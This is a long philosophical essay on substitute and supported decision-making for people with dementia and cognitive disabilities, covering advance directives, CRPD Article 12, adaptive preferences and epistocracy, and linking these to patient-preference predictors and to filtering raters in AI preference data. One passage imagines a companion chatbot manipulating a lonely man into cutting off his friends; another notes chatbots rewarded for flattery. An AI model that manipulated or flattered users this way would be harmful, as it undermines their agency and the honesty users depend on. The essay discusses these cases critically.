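In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying lunch, from *critical interests*, which concern living the kind of life one believes to be good. As Hershenov explains in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, Dworkin thought critical interests that someone formed while autonomous survive even if dementia prevents her from recognizing them. Dworkin called the authority of her earlier decisions *precedent autonomy*. On his view, her son has a good reason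 to keep the sausages away from her.

Dworkin applied this to the much harder case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed cheerful and enjoyed simple pleasures. He asked readers to suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented. He thought respect for her autonomy would then count in favour of letting her die, even though she was enjoying her life.

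Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such documents may know little about what living with dementia is like, and that Margo's present experience deserves priority. Dresser also questioned whether Margo is still the same person as the woman who signed. If the disease destroys enough of her memory and personality, the woman who signed may have no more right to decide for Margo than a stranger.

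Hart (2025), in *Research Advance Directives*, rejects that argument. Hart thinks a person can persist through her tastes, gestures, manners and love of music even after her memory fails. This may answer Dresser's point about identity, but it also strengthens Margo's claim to be heard, because if her tastes help to make her the same person, what she enjoys today is part of who she is. Hart accepts something like this for medical research, where an earlier agreement should never force an unwilling patient to take part. But Hart treats earlier instructions about medical treatment as final. Hart's reason is that they apply when patients can no longer express a view, but Margo could still show that she was happy.

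The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between Dworkin and Dresser in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agreed with Dworkin that values matter more than passing desires, but argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease still have values. In her account, people value something if they think it is worth caring about and would consider it a loss or a mistake to stop caring. They don't need to remember their whole lives or plan ahead to do this. One of her examples is Dr B., a retired academic with Alzheimer's disease, who took a researcher's project seriously as worthwhile work and thought much less of the games at his day centre.

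These views have different consequences for replacing present wishes with idealized ones:

- **Dworkin** would allow it if the idealized wishes come from values the person really held. That gives no support for inventing values for Saikewicz, who could only have had experiential interests on this account.
- **Dresser** would give an idealized wish little authority if it came only from an earlier self and conflicted with what the person now enjoys or suffers.
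- **Jaworska** would keep the person's present values and correct only her mistakes about how to pursue them. If a retired teacher with dementia wants to go and help at a school that closed years ago, her family could arrange for her to read with her grandchildren.

On Jaworska's view, the woman's wish to eat sausages deserves no special protection if she merely likes the smell. A new value would deserve protection, such as caring more about sharing meals with her friends than about what is on the plate, but a system that learned only from her old emails would miss that change.

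### Software that predicts patients' choices

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could replace surrogates. The rule was to assume that people want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. They proposed improving the rule with data on how preferences vary with characteristics such as age and religion.

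The rule came from surveys of the general public, in which most people said that life without those abilities would be no better than death. But someone born with a severe cognitive disability may live happily without some of those abilities. Applying the rule to that person could mean mistaking other people's fear of disability for the person's own wish to die.

Critics of population-based predictors also objected that a patient's demographic group does not reveal her own reasons. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a *personalized patient preference predictor*, a language model trained further on an individual's own data, such as emails, medical records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are still working on a prototype, but other researchers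 have tested related ideas.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation. Its models used demographic information, data likely to be in health records, or richer information about personal preferences. All of them predicted this more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. However, 63% of people wanted resuscitation in the sample Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey. Although the samples differ, predicting "yes" for everyone would probably come within about eight points of the best model's accuracy.

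Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in Singapore to train a chatbot as their personal representative. The participants then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, and agreed with the chatbot's decision about resuscitation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The participants were mostly well educated, and most people would probably give the same answer in some of the situations, such as a treatable infection. But six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so a stranger may have to decide if software does not.

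*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of an individual's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, but this produced little or no systematic improvement in predicting that individual's other choices. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to them was right 82% of the time when it had to pick a patient. Newer language models may make better use of such examples. Still, the result supports the worry, discussed by Earp and colleagues, that a model might fall back on common opinions when predicting the choice of a patient whose own opinions were different. They regard this as a technical problem that better training could solve.

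*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such software is unnecessary if a man wrote in his emails what he would want, because his family can read them. If he didn't, the model will produce a plausible answer without good evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that finds an email from 1990 in which a man says he would never want to live unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. Few relatives would find that message among thousands, so the software would be useful, but mostly for finding the email. His family could then judge for themselves whether he meant it.

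Missing data are a particular problem for people who write little, have no internet access, or express themselves mainly through gestures. Earp and colleagues say that future models could also learn from video and sound. But the predictor is meant to recover the preferences someone held when last autonomous, and Saikewicz never was. Population data also omit people who cannot complete surveys. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using predictors, but concerns included bias against minority groups and the possibility that hospitals would use the software to deny expensive care.

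### A correct prediction is not a decision

Suppose a pollster could predict with 99% accuracy how Alajos Kiss, the Hungarian man who lost the right to vote under guardianship, would have voted. An official who used the prediction to fill in a ballot for him would almost certainly choose the right party, but Kiss would still not have voted. He would have had no chance to change his mind, spoil the ballot or stay at home.

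A surrogate can also have authority without being accurate. A woman may appoint her sister to make medical decisions for her, knowing that her sister sometimes misjudges her, because she wants someone who loves her to decide. The appointment still stands if a computer predicts her wishes slightly better. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decisions are made or about who makes them, and suggest letting people choose in advance between a surrogate and a predictor.

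A prediction can become the person's own decision if they approve it. Earp and colleagues welcome other researchers' suggestion that software could draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. An AI system that infers what a user or rater wants could also show them the inference before acting on it. This does not help someone who cannot understand the draft, and her objections may then be the only check on what others decide on her behalf.

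## Can people be helped to decide instead of being replaced?

People can often decide for themselves if they get help. A man who signs whatever his bank sends him may choose sensibly once somebody explains his options in plain words and gives him a week to think. Supported decision-making would make such help the normal response when people have trouble deciding, so that nobody has to decide for them. But the evidence that it improves decisions is patchy, and the approach is hard to apply to people who express very little or whose choices put them in danger.

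### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, states that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". It requires governments to give them access to any support they need to exercise that capacity.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, divides legal capacity into standing and agency. Standing lets a person hold rights, and agency lets her act on them. A country might let a woman with an intellectual disability own a house but refuse to recognize the contract when she sells it. The committee holds that she is entitled to both standing and agency, however poor her decision-making skills are. It rejects even functional tests of mental capacity, partly because governments use them in ways that discriminate against disabled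 people and because it doubts that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind.

On this interpretation, countries have to end *substitute decision-making*. The committee uses the term for systems that take away a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, let someone else appoint the decision-maker, and base the decision on the person's supposed best interests. Offering support while keeping guardianship is not enough. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, whoever acts for her must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of asking what would be best for her.

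Legal scholars dispute whether Article 12 goes that far. Series and Nilsson (2018) explain in *Article 12 CRPD* that the article's ambiguity allowed governments to sign even if they could not imagine abolishing guardianship. At that time, no country had fully abolished substitute decision-making. Disabled people's organizations played an unusually large part in the negotiations, but people with dementia, who may be the main group affected in industrialized countries, seem to have played little part. Some disabled people and users of psychiatric services also disagree with the committee and favour functional tests in mental health care. Series and Nilsson warn that dismissing their views as "false consciousness" would silence them in the way the convention is meant to prevent.

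### What support consists of

Suppose Leo, who has an intellectual disability, has to choose between staying in a group home and renting a flat near his brother. A housing worker gives him a page of short sentences and photographs that compares the two, including the money he would have left each week. He visits both, spends a weekend at the flat and takes a month to decide. Because he finds it hard to speak in meetings, he uses picture cards to show what worries him. He chooses a friend, Ana, to go with him and help him think through the options. A written agreement names her as his supporter and lists the decisions she helps with, so the landlord can check who she is, but Leo signs the lease himself.

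The committee says support must cost little or nothing and be available even to a person who needs a great deal of it or communicates in a way that few people understand. Leo must be able to refuse help or dismiss Ana at any time, and an outsider who thinks she is ignoring his wishes must have a way to challenge her. Leo must also be able to write down his wishes for a time when he may be unable to express them, and to decide when that document takes effect.

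A kind guardian might have let Leo move too. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Groll to explain why that would differ from supported decision-making. The guardian would weigh Leo's wish against his safety and comfort, and might decide that the wish matters most because Leo would be miserable in the group home. Leo would get the flat, but the guardian would have made the decision. When Leo decides with support, his choice works more like an order, and nobody else is supposed to weigh up whether moving is good for him.

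### Rose's refusal

Barclay describes the real case of a 50-year-old Australian woman with a severe cognitive disability, whom she calls Rose. Rose's legs were so swollen and painful that she had trouble walking. She was terrified of doctors, but after a lot of support she agreed to see one, who eventually diagnosed lymphoma, a type of blood cancer.

Rose refused further treatment. Several people close to her talked to her about the illness, what treatment would involve and what would happen without it, but she did not change her mind. She told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot her in them whenever she left the house, and that she just wanted them to stop. Those involved in her care concluded that she had received extensive support and that they had to respect her decision. She died of the untreated lymphoma.

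Without support, Rose might never have seen a doctor. But Barclay doubts she understood that she would die, or what dying means, and does not believe any amount of support would have changed this. Rose would probably have failed a functional test that C, the man in Broadmoor who refused an amputation, passed.

Barclay argues that advocates of supported decision-making have oversimplified what respect requires. People with cognitive disabilities have suffered from medical neglect as well as from guardians who ignored their wishes. When carers take a deeply confused refusal of treatment as an order, they stop considering whether the person's life is worth saving, and this can suggest that it matters less than other people's lives. Barclay says it can suggest this even if the carers sincerely believe otherwise, because what an action expresses depends partly on the society around it. Men's compliments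 on female colleagues' looks, for example, could be demeaning even when the men meant well.

Barclay does not conclude that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. A substitute might also have refused it, because months of treatment could have caused her intolerable distress. But the substitute would have had to weigh that distress against her life and admit that the choice was tragic. The drawback is that a substitute who is allowed to weigh Rose's wishes can also overrule them. Barclay acknowledges that substitutes have often abused that power or let their own values cloud their judgement.

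### Why the "best" interpretation may not be the "true" one

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that asking people what they want can change what they want, so it is a mistake to read "best interpretation" as the most accurate account of a person's wants, as many people do. In one example, a man is unsure what to eat until his friend mentions that they have not had fish for a long time. "Oh yes, fish. Perfect," he says. The man formed his wish for fish in response to the suggestion, rather than having a hidden wish that his friend uncovered.

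This kind of influence can also be harmful. Skowron imagines a carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever a woman tries something independent, but never when she does something that keeps her dependent. After some years, the woman may truly not want to be independent, and the carer could report this accurately. A better carer might tell her about options she had never heard of, which could also change what she wants. Judging carers only by how accurately they report her wishes would not distinguish between the two. Studies that score surrogates on how well they predict a patient's choices have the same problem.

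Skowron would therefore judge the whole process of interpretation, using the rights in the convention as a guide. For example, an interpreter may start by assuming that a woman wants the chance of a paid job, but must give her an opportunity to say she does not. Accuracy still matters, but an accurate report of a preference produced by abuse would not be the best interpretation.

Skowron discusses critics who doubt that anyone can know enough to apply the committee's standard. Mary Donnelly objects that it abandons "epistemic humility", and Adrian Ward had already warned of decisions that reflect the supporter's values "masquerading" as the disabled person's own. Skowron thinks such criticisms mainly affect the accuracy reading. He avoids some of them in his own reading by admitting that interpreters contribute something, but somebody still has to decide which contributions are acceptable.

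Even the phrase "will and preferences" can introduce a coherence filter. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's current preferences from their *will*, which rests on deeply held values that are reasonably stable and coherent. If the will takes priority, others may set aside what people with conflicting values say they want. Skowron objects that mixed feelings are normal, as when someone says "I love him, but I don't love him". He thinks appeals to a more unified self can favour an imaginary person over the real one.

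### Pressure, conflicting wishes and danger

Supporters can pressure people into decisions. The committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of *undue influence*, and says protection against it must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. Skowron's controlling carer would be hard to detect from these signs, because each of her questions sounds considerate. Barclay notes that legal commentators have found supported decision-making misused in ways that closely resemble abuses of guardianship. Such abuse may be harder to notice, because the documents carry the person's own signature.

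Support also may not resolve a conflict between two things a person wants. Skowron imagines Gary, a man with a severe learning disability who enjoys his life but has been terrified of hospitals since a traumatic experience in childhood. He probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can treat. Gary wants to live and to stay away from hospitals, and he may be too frightened to think about the choice at all. Somebody else may have to decide for him, and Skowron insists that they should openly say they are doing so, and not claim to have found what Gary "authentically" wants.

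In an emergency there may be no time for support. Another of Skowron's examples is Iris, who has recurrent depression and has attempted suicide before, but has usually sought help when she felt herself getting worse. This time she says she wants to die and turns the crisis team away. Skowron thinks coercion could be acceptable if the danger is imminent and the law would treat people without disabilities the same way. Skowron also requires either a realistic prospect that Iris will later take part in voluntary support that could change her mind, or real doubt about what she wants that could be cleared up afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's demand that countries abolish forced treatment and respect disabled people's decisions even in a crisis.

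### People who express almost nothing

Someone who does not speak can still show that he dislikes a song, enjoys a meal or feels uncomfortable with a particular care worker. People who know him well can act on those signs. But they may learn nothing from his gestures about how to manage his savings or whether he should have a feeding tube.

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that a trustee could do some or all of such a person's reasoning for him, much as an artificial leg does the work of a missing one. Barclay doubts this can work. His love of food does not mean he would refuse a feeding tube, since many people who love food would accept one if they kept choking. A runner chooses to put on her artificial leg, but he may have no way to accept or dismiss his trustee. The difficulty resembles the one in the case of Joseph Saikewicz, where the court attributed a decision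 to a man who had never been able to make one.

Barclay compares the trustee to a man called Ken who constantly tells people what his partner thinks. Ken is offensive partly because he assumes her mind is simple enough for him to know so well. In Barclay's view, we show more respect for people with profound disabilities by admitting that much of their inner life is hidden from us. Someone who then has to decide about the feeding tube should say that the decision is their own.

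Some people who seem completely unresponsive may be able to communicate with the right equipment. *Empowering the voiceless* (Istace, 2022) describes brain-scanning research that began when a patient whom doctors had thought unaware changed her brain activity on request. In a later study, about 10% of apparently unaware patients could do this, and one answered yes-or-no questions. A person's silence is therefore poor evidence that they have no wishes. However, the method was slow, tiring and not yet suitable for ordinary care, and the patient could only answer the questions doctors chose.

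### Does support help?

*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviews 140 articles on ways to involve people with mental illness in planning their treatment, such as helping them write a plan for a future crisis. Results were better in studies that compared people before and after the support than in studies with a control group. People often join such programmes when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. For depression, all three before-and-after studies found a significant improvement, but none of the six controlled studies found a significant difference. For quality of life, one controlled study found better results with support and six found no significant difference.

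Other results were better. Eight of 13 studies found significant improvements in general psychiatric symptoms, though some had no control group, and two of three controlled studies found that support made people feel more empowered. Several trials had too few participants or did not deliver the support as planned. The review also included *shared* decision-making, in which patients and clinicians decide together, so it does not test only what the committee wants.

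Disabled people should not have to prove that deciding for themselves improves their health, because nobody else has to. But it does matter whether support helps them understand their options. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*. They interviewed 30 patients about a hypothetical treatment, using a clinical version of the MacArthur tests. They randomly chose 14 of them to see three aids as well: a brain scan, a diagram of the medicine's effect, and the medicine in its box. These were the average scores:

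| Ability | Highest possible score | Without aids | With aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | 6 | 5.27 | 4.85 |
| **Appreciation** | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
| **Reasoning** | 8 | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| **Stating a choice** | 2 | 1.94 | 1.79 |

The patients who saw the aids did slightly worse on every measure, but all the differences could be due to chance. With so few patients, the study had only about a 37% chance of detecting a real effect on understanding of the size it observed. Scores also had little room to improve, especially in appreciation, where every patient without aids got full marks. More than half of the patients were university graduates, and all came from one private practice.

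Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and the diagram were too complicated. Earlier trials they summarize also had mixed results. In one, patients understood a slideshow and an improved consent form equally well, but explaining the information again was associated with better understanding. A review of other studies also found that longer discussions and better consent forms helped. Repeating explanations and allowing more time for discussion may therefore help more than visual aids, at least for people with mild dementia.

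### What countries have done

*IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (International Disability Alliance, 2025) collects the committee's reviews of governments up to September 2025. All ten reviews from 2025, covering nine countries and the European Union, find fault with how disabled people can use their legal capacity. Finland has a supported decision-making service, but the committee found that its scope was limited and that large numbers of people were still under guardianship.

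Belgium had changed its law to prioritize helping people decide over having someone else decide for them. But in 2024 the committee cited reports that the number of people under guardianship was rising, and noted that the judges who supervise guardians were overworked. Belgium lacked figures on how many of these people only had assistance, so they may account for part of the rise.

Costa Rica went further by abolishing guardianship, but then partly reversed course. According to the committee, a family procedure code approved in 2019 repealed the article that recognized disabled people's legal capacity. In 2023 a mental health law brought back a "guarantor", whose role the committee feared could come close to a guardian's. In Azerbaijan, the committee found that some measures officially described as support let other people decide.

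These reviews are better evidence about laws than about people's lives. The committee applies its own strict interpretation, so any country that keeps guardianship fails, even if it uses guardianship rarely and most people get good support.

### When the question causes the inconsistency

Psychologists have long believed that people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes when in doubt. *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes an interview published by the researcher Mark Rapley that suggests another explanation for some of their answers. A woman called Anne answered "no" to a survey question, but the interviewer needed "never", "sometimes" or "usually". The interviewer suggested each of these in turn, and Anne changed her answer to fit the form only after the third. She may have given in, but she could also have reasonably concluded that the interviewer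 needed a different answer, because her first one kept being refused.

Pilnick and colleagues also recorded eight meetings about the futures of young people with intellectual disabilities who were leaving school. At one, staff invited a young man called Stephen to put anything he wanted on the agenda. After a pause, he said he couldn't think of anything. His parents had nothing to add either, but his father later raised transport, and staff told him it was outside the scope of the meeting. Stephen's answer, like his father's, does not show that he had no wishes about the future.

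According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, people with cognitive limitations often have trouble with negative wording, complicated rating scales, and questions about time or frequency. They are more likely to give biased answers to more demanding questions. Photographs and other visual aids can make answering easier.

Suppose a woman wants to live with her sister and does not want to live alone. Yes-or-no questions confuse her 40% of the time, and when she is confused she says yes. If an interviewer asks about each arrangement separately, she will say yes to both 40% of the time and seem not to know what she wants. If the interviewer shows her photographs of the two homes and asks her to point to the one she wants, her habit of saying yes cannot affect her answer. If she understands the photographs, the inconsistency disappears, even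 though her preference hasn't changed.

In value learning, the noisy-choice model would give her a low $b$ with the first set of questions and a high $b$ with the second. So $b$ measures how well a person can answer a particular kind of question. A designer who treats it as a trait of hers will give her less influence because the questions were badly designed.

However, a new question can also create a preference, as the remark about fish did, and an interviewer who keeps rephrasing until the answers match may be repeating what happened to Anne. It would help to swap the positions of the photographs and have someone else ask again on another day. If the woman always points to the one on the right, the new question has only replaced one bias with another. If she picks her sister's home every time, the yes-or-no questions were probably at fault. If she keeps changing her answer however anyone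 asks, she may be undecided or, like Gary, want two things she cannot have together.

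## When is it justified to set a preference aside?

Setting a preference aside is easiest to justify when someone can show that a fault produced the particular answer, without relying on the answer being unusual. If a rater scores a reply that never loaded on her screen, her score contains no information about the reply. It is harder to justify when the supposed fault lies in what the person knows or how she has lived, because somebody else then has to decide that it is a fault. Inconsistency may be a symptom of such a fault, but people with no fault can also be inconsistent, and some of the most poorly founded preferences are perfectly consistent.

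### The strongest reasons for filtering

The case for removing an answer is strongest when there is no opinion behind it, because deleting it takes nothing away from the person who gave it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered almost at random when interviewers asked them the same political question again later. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can also change its results dramatically, which suggests that some people otherwise pick an answer just to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this reasoning to chatbots, and attribute 25 of 44 large changes in people's scores for an identical exchange to non-attitudes, meaning answers with no opinion behind them.

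The researchers do not recommend excluding every unstable answer, though. People often construct a preference on the spot, and may choose A over B but then give B the higher score. In these cases the researchers recommend asking a better question and interpreting the answers cautiously. They also accept that it can be reasonable to train a model on a weak preference, such as that of someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. To distinguish a constructed preference from a non-attitude, they ask whether the content gives anyone a plausible basis for a preference. Researchers make that judgement, and they may miss a reason that matters to the rater. For example, a grieving man might find a chatbot's cheerful greeting annoying one day and comforting the next.

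Factual error is another good reason to set a preference aside. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that people say they want accurate AI but often reward answers that flatter them or match what they already believe. For example, a man who thinks antibiotics cure colds may give a low score to a chatbot that correctly tells him they don't. Ignoring his score respects his wish for accurate information. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy against outside evidence, such as how well a system's forecasts turn out, and make it part of a "floor" that no preference can override. One advantage over filtering raters is that nobody has to decide which people are unreliable. The man's other preferences, such as how much detail he likes, can still count in full.

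The floor also includes honesty, which prevents one kind of paternalism. A system that optimized only for results might exaggerate a drug's benefits because hopeful patients are more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan rule this out no matter how well it works.

Their case is weaker when they add lawfulness as a requirement and accept that the floor excludes "a vast array of actual human preferences". They treat unjust laws as a separate problem. But the people who most need help against such laws, like Carrie Buck, whom Virginia lawfully sterilized, often have the least influence over them.

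Manipulation can also give us reason to distrust a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects people's agency or has shaped what they want. Suppose a companion chatbot gradually persuades a lonely man that his friends are not worth seeing. He may then give it the highest rating every time. A coherence filter would keep his ratings, since manipulation can make someone's preferences very stable. A developer would have to look at how his preferences changed over time to detect the manipulation.

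### Adaptive preferences

Oppression can shape people's wishes even when no individual manipulates them. Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes meeting severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

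Nussbaum proposes a list of *central capabilities*, opportunities that a society should guarantee to everyone, such as being able to be well nourished. A habitual preference for going without one of these does not count against guaranteeing it. But people remain free not to use the opportunity, so someone with plenty of food can still fast. Nussbaum rejects giving every existing preference equal standing because that would leave unjust institutions alone as long as their victims did not complain. She also rejects working out what is good for people while ignoring what they want, because that would show too little respect for their experience.

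This is much easier to defend than removing a person's input from a dataset, because Nussbaum distrusts a preference to give the person more options. She also notes that the women were happy with the changes and would not choose to go back. That is good evidence, though people who have been successfully manipulated may also approve of the result. And perhaps the women had always wanted better health but did not know what was possible, in which case they lacked information and there was nothing wrong with their values.

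Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) raises the worry that Nussbaum's method is circular. Her list is supposed to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but a preference counts as reliable only if it is for the things on the list. Anyone who sincerely rejects an item is therefore excluded from the discussion that could have removed that item from the list.

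### When disabled people say they are happy

Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* summarizes evidence that disabled people report well-being as high as other people's, and sometimes higher. Many people without disabilities find this so surprising that researchers call it the "disability paradox". One way to explain away these reports is to say that disabled people have adapted to a bad situation.

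Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), objects that this explanation assumes what it is supposed to prove. A preference is adaptive only if the person has adjusted to something bad, and whether disability is bad overall is the point in dispute. Barnes cites Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind and felt inclined to refuse a cure, and Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer who wrote about the pleasure of speeding through the streets in her power chair. Both knew that disability made some parts of life harder. Barnes accepts that such people could be wrong about their own lives, but thinks their testimony is much better evidence than the guesses of people who have never been disabled. She compares dismissing their views to the old claim that gay people only seemed happy because sin had confused them. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're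 Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, discusses the same kind of dismissal.

Barnes would still distrust contentment with abuse, exploitation or deprivation, because in those cases one person or group is wronging another. She regards a disability as a fact about the person, like their sex or sexuality.

This distinction is hard to apply to someone who is badly treated because of a disability. A deaf woman may be right that deafness has enriched her life but wrong to accept that no employer will hire her. If a survey asks only how satisfied she is with her life, her answer will combine both judgments. Barnes's argument is about physical disability, so it offers less guidance about someone like Joseph Saikewicz, who could not describe his life, although the same caution about outsiders' guesses seems wise.

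### Whose interests, and whose entitlements?

Begon thinks the argument over adaptive preferences confuses two kinds of unreliability. A preference can be a poor guide to the person's own interests, or a poor guide to what justice owes people. Here are her main examples:

| Example | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what justice requires? |
|---|---|---|
| **A kidnap victim who has become attached to the kidnapper and does not want to leave** | Yes | Yes |
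| **The fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour** | Yes | No, because nobody owes him grapes |
| **A poor widow who goes hungry so her children can eat** | Possibly not | Yes |
| **A person who wants enough to eat** | No | No |

Amartya Sen gives the example of a survey in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were in worse health. Begon, following the philosopher Serene Khader, argues that a widow's choices may be quite rational. She may care more about her children than herself, or expect them to look after her later. But her lack of complaint doesn't justify giving widowers priority for medical care.

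So a preference can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. If the widow asks a chatbot for a cheap meal that her children will like, the chatbot should help her. But a developer should not conclude from thousands of similar requests that women need less food than men. A filter that gives each rater a single reliability weight cannot make this distinction.

Begon considers a preference a poor guide to justice if the person formed it without ever having had the opportunity they reject. This test avoids Nussbaum's circle because it requires only that people have had the opportunity, and leaves them free to decide that it is worthless. A nun who gave up a comfortable life passes the test, while a woman who has never had any money of her own does not.

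But some people can never have the experience the test requires. Begon thinks deaf and blind people usually pass, because they use their senses in other ways and much of their disadvantage comes from how society treats them. However, she thinks severe paralysis unavoidably removes a central capability. A man paralysed from birth could therefore say that his life is good, but his opinion that mobility is not essential to a good life would not count towards the list. Begon stresses that this does not make him irrational. He may still reasonably feel that others have excluded him from a question he knows more about than they do.

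Coherence is a poor way to detect adaptation. In *Disadvantage, disagreement, and disability*, Begon (2021) considers a woman who stays with an abusive partner but values control over her own body. Comparing her values with her situation shows that the relationship is bad for her by her own standards. This comparison fails for someone whose whole outlook has adapted, such as a disabled person who has absorbed so many prejudices about disabled people that a life without work or education seems fair.

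A filter that drops inconsistent people would make this worse, because it would keep a person who fully accepts being excluded and drop a woman who has begun to doubt that she deserves abuse. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman who put up with a violent marriage for years because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, but who eventually left and began helping other women report their husbands to the police. A survey taken while she was changing her mind might well have recorded contradictory answers.

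### A competence test for voters

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about *epistocracy*, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Its supporters point out that many voters lack basic political knowledge and propose, for example, that only people who pass a test should vote. David Estlund's reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008), known as the *demographic objection*, is that the people who pass may share biases that outweigh the benefits of their knowledge. Some of these biases may follow race, class or gender, and others may be impossible to correct because nobody has identified them.

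Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, explain the statistical mistake with an example from medicine. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already at risk. Similarly, knowledge may help every voter choose well, yet knowledgeable voters as a group may still choose worse than others.

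Suppose a town of 1,000 voters has to decide whether to keep its buses, and that keeping them is the better choice. Knowing the facts makes everyone ten percentage points more likely to vote for the buses, but car owners have had more time to learn the facts and care less about the outcome:

| | Number of people | Share voting to keep the buses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car owners who pass a knowledge test** | 400 | 40% |
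| **Car owners who fail** | 100 | 30% |
| **Bus users who pass** | 100 | 75% |
| **Bus users who fail** | 400 | 65% |

If everyone votes, the buses win with 52.5%. If only those who pass the test vote, the buses lose with 47%.

The same thing could happen with a coherence filter. Even if being consistent improves each person's judgement, the people who are already consistent may have something else in common that makes their judgements worse. A developer can check for this by comparing the accuracy of consistent and inconsistent people, but only on questions with known answers.

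The demographic objection gives us no reason to think that the excluded people would choose better. Bus users have biases of their own, and in another town they might be the ones who are wrong. Ingham and Wiens acknowledge that the objection does not justify giving everyone a vote. It undermines the claim that filtering will improve decisions, but showing that filtering is unfair requires a further argument, such as that people should have a say in rules that affect them.

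### Estimating what people would want if they knew more

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Jason Brennan argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection. The most interesting is *enlightened preference voting*, in which everybody votes and the government estimates how they would have voted if they had been well informed. It works roughly as follows:

1. Everyone votes, answers some factual questions and gives details such as age, sex and income.
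2. Statisticians estimate how votes vary with knowledge within each group.
3. They predict how each person would have voted with a perfect score on the factual questions but the same personal details.
4. They add up the predictions.

A simple version of the model for the second step is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bK + cG + d(K \times G),$$

where $P$ is the probability that someone votes for the buses, $K$ is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and $G$ is 1 for bus users and 0 for car owners. The last term allows knowledge to affect the two groups differently. For the third step, the statisticians set $K$ to 1 for everyone and leave $G$ as it is.

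The political scientist Scott Althaus applied this kind of method to American opinion surveys in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). He found that differences in knowledge between groups distorted the overall measure of what the public wanted, and that on some questions the estimated majority position changed to the opposite side.

In the town, the method applies the 40% support for the buses among informed car owners to all 500 car owners, and the 75% support among informed bus users to all 500 bus users. The buses then win with 57.5%. Both groups keep their full share of influence, which is an improvement on a test that excludes most of the bus users.

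But the 100 informed bus users now speak for the 400 others, and they may be unusual. Perhaps they studied the issue because they already loved the buses. If only 55% of the other 400 would be in favour after learning what the service costs, a fully informed town would vote narrowly against the buses, with 49.5% support. The survey results would be the same in either case. Brennan grants that the correction may be imperfect but thinks it would remove more demographic bias than any existing democracy does. That may be true of traits that statisticians record, but Estlund also worried about traits that nobody has thought to record.

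The method works worst for groups with few or no well-informed members. If no one with a severe intellectual disability gets a perfect score, the statisticians have to guess how knowledge would affect people in that group, probably by assuming it affects them as it does everybody else. Whoever writes the factual questions also strongly influences the result, because a test on public finances and a test on bus timetables would identify different people as informed.

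Enlightened preference voting is a form of replacement, so the objection to filling in a ballot for Alajos Kiss also applies to it. Someone who voted against the buses could learn that the official count lists her as a probable supporter. Publishing the raw votes, as Brennan proposes, would at least let everyone see how much the correction changed the count.

Developers could correct their rating data in the same way. In PluriHarms, however, this would probably not bring back the lenient view of harm, because demographic traits barely predicted which raters a consistency filter would drop.

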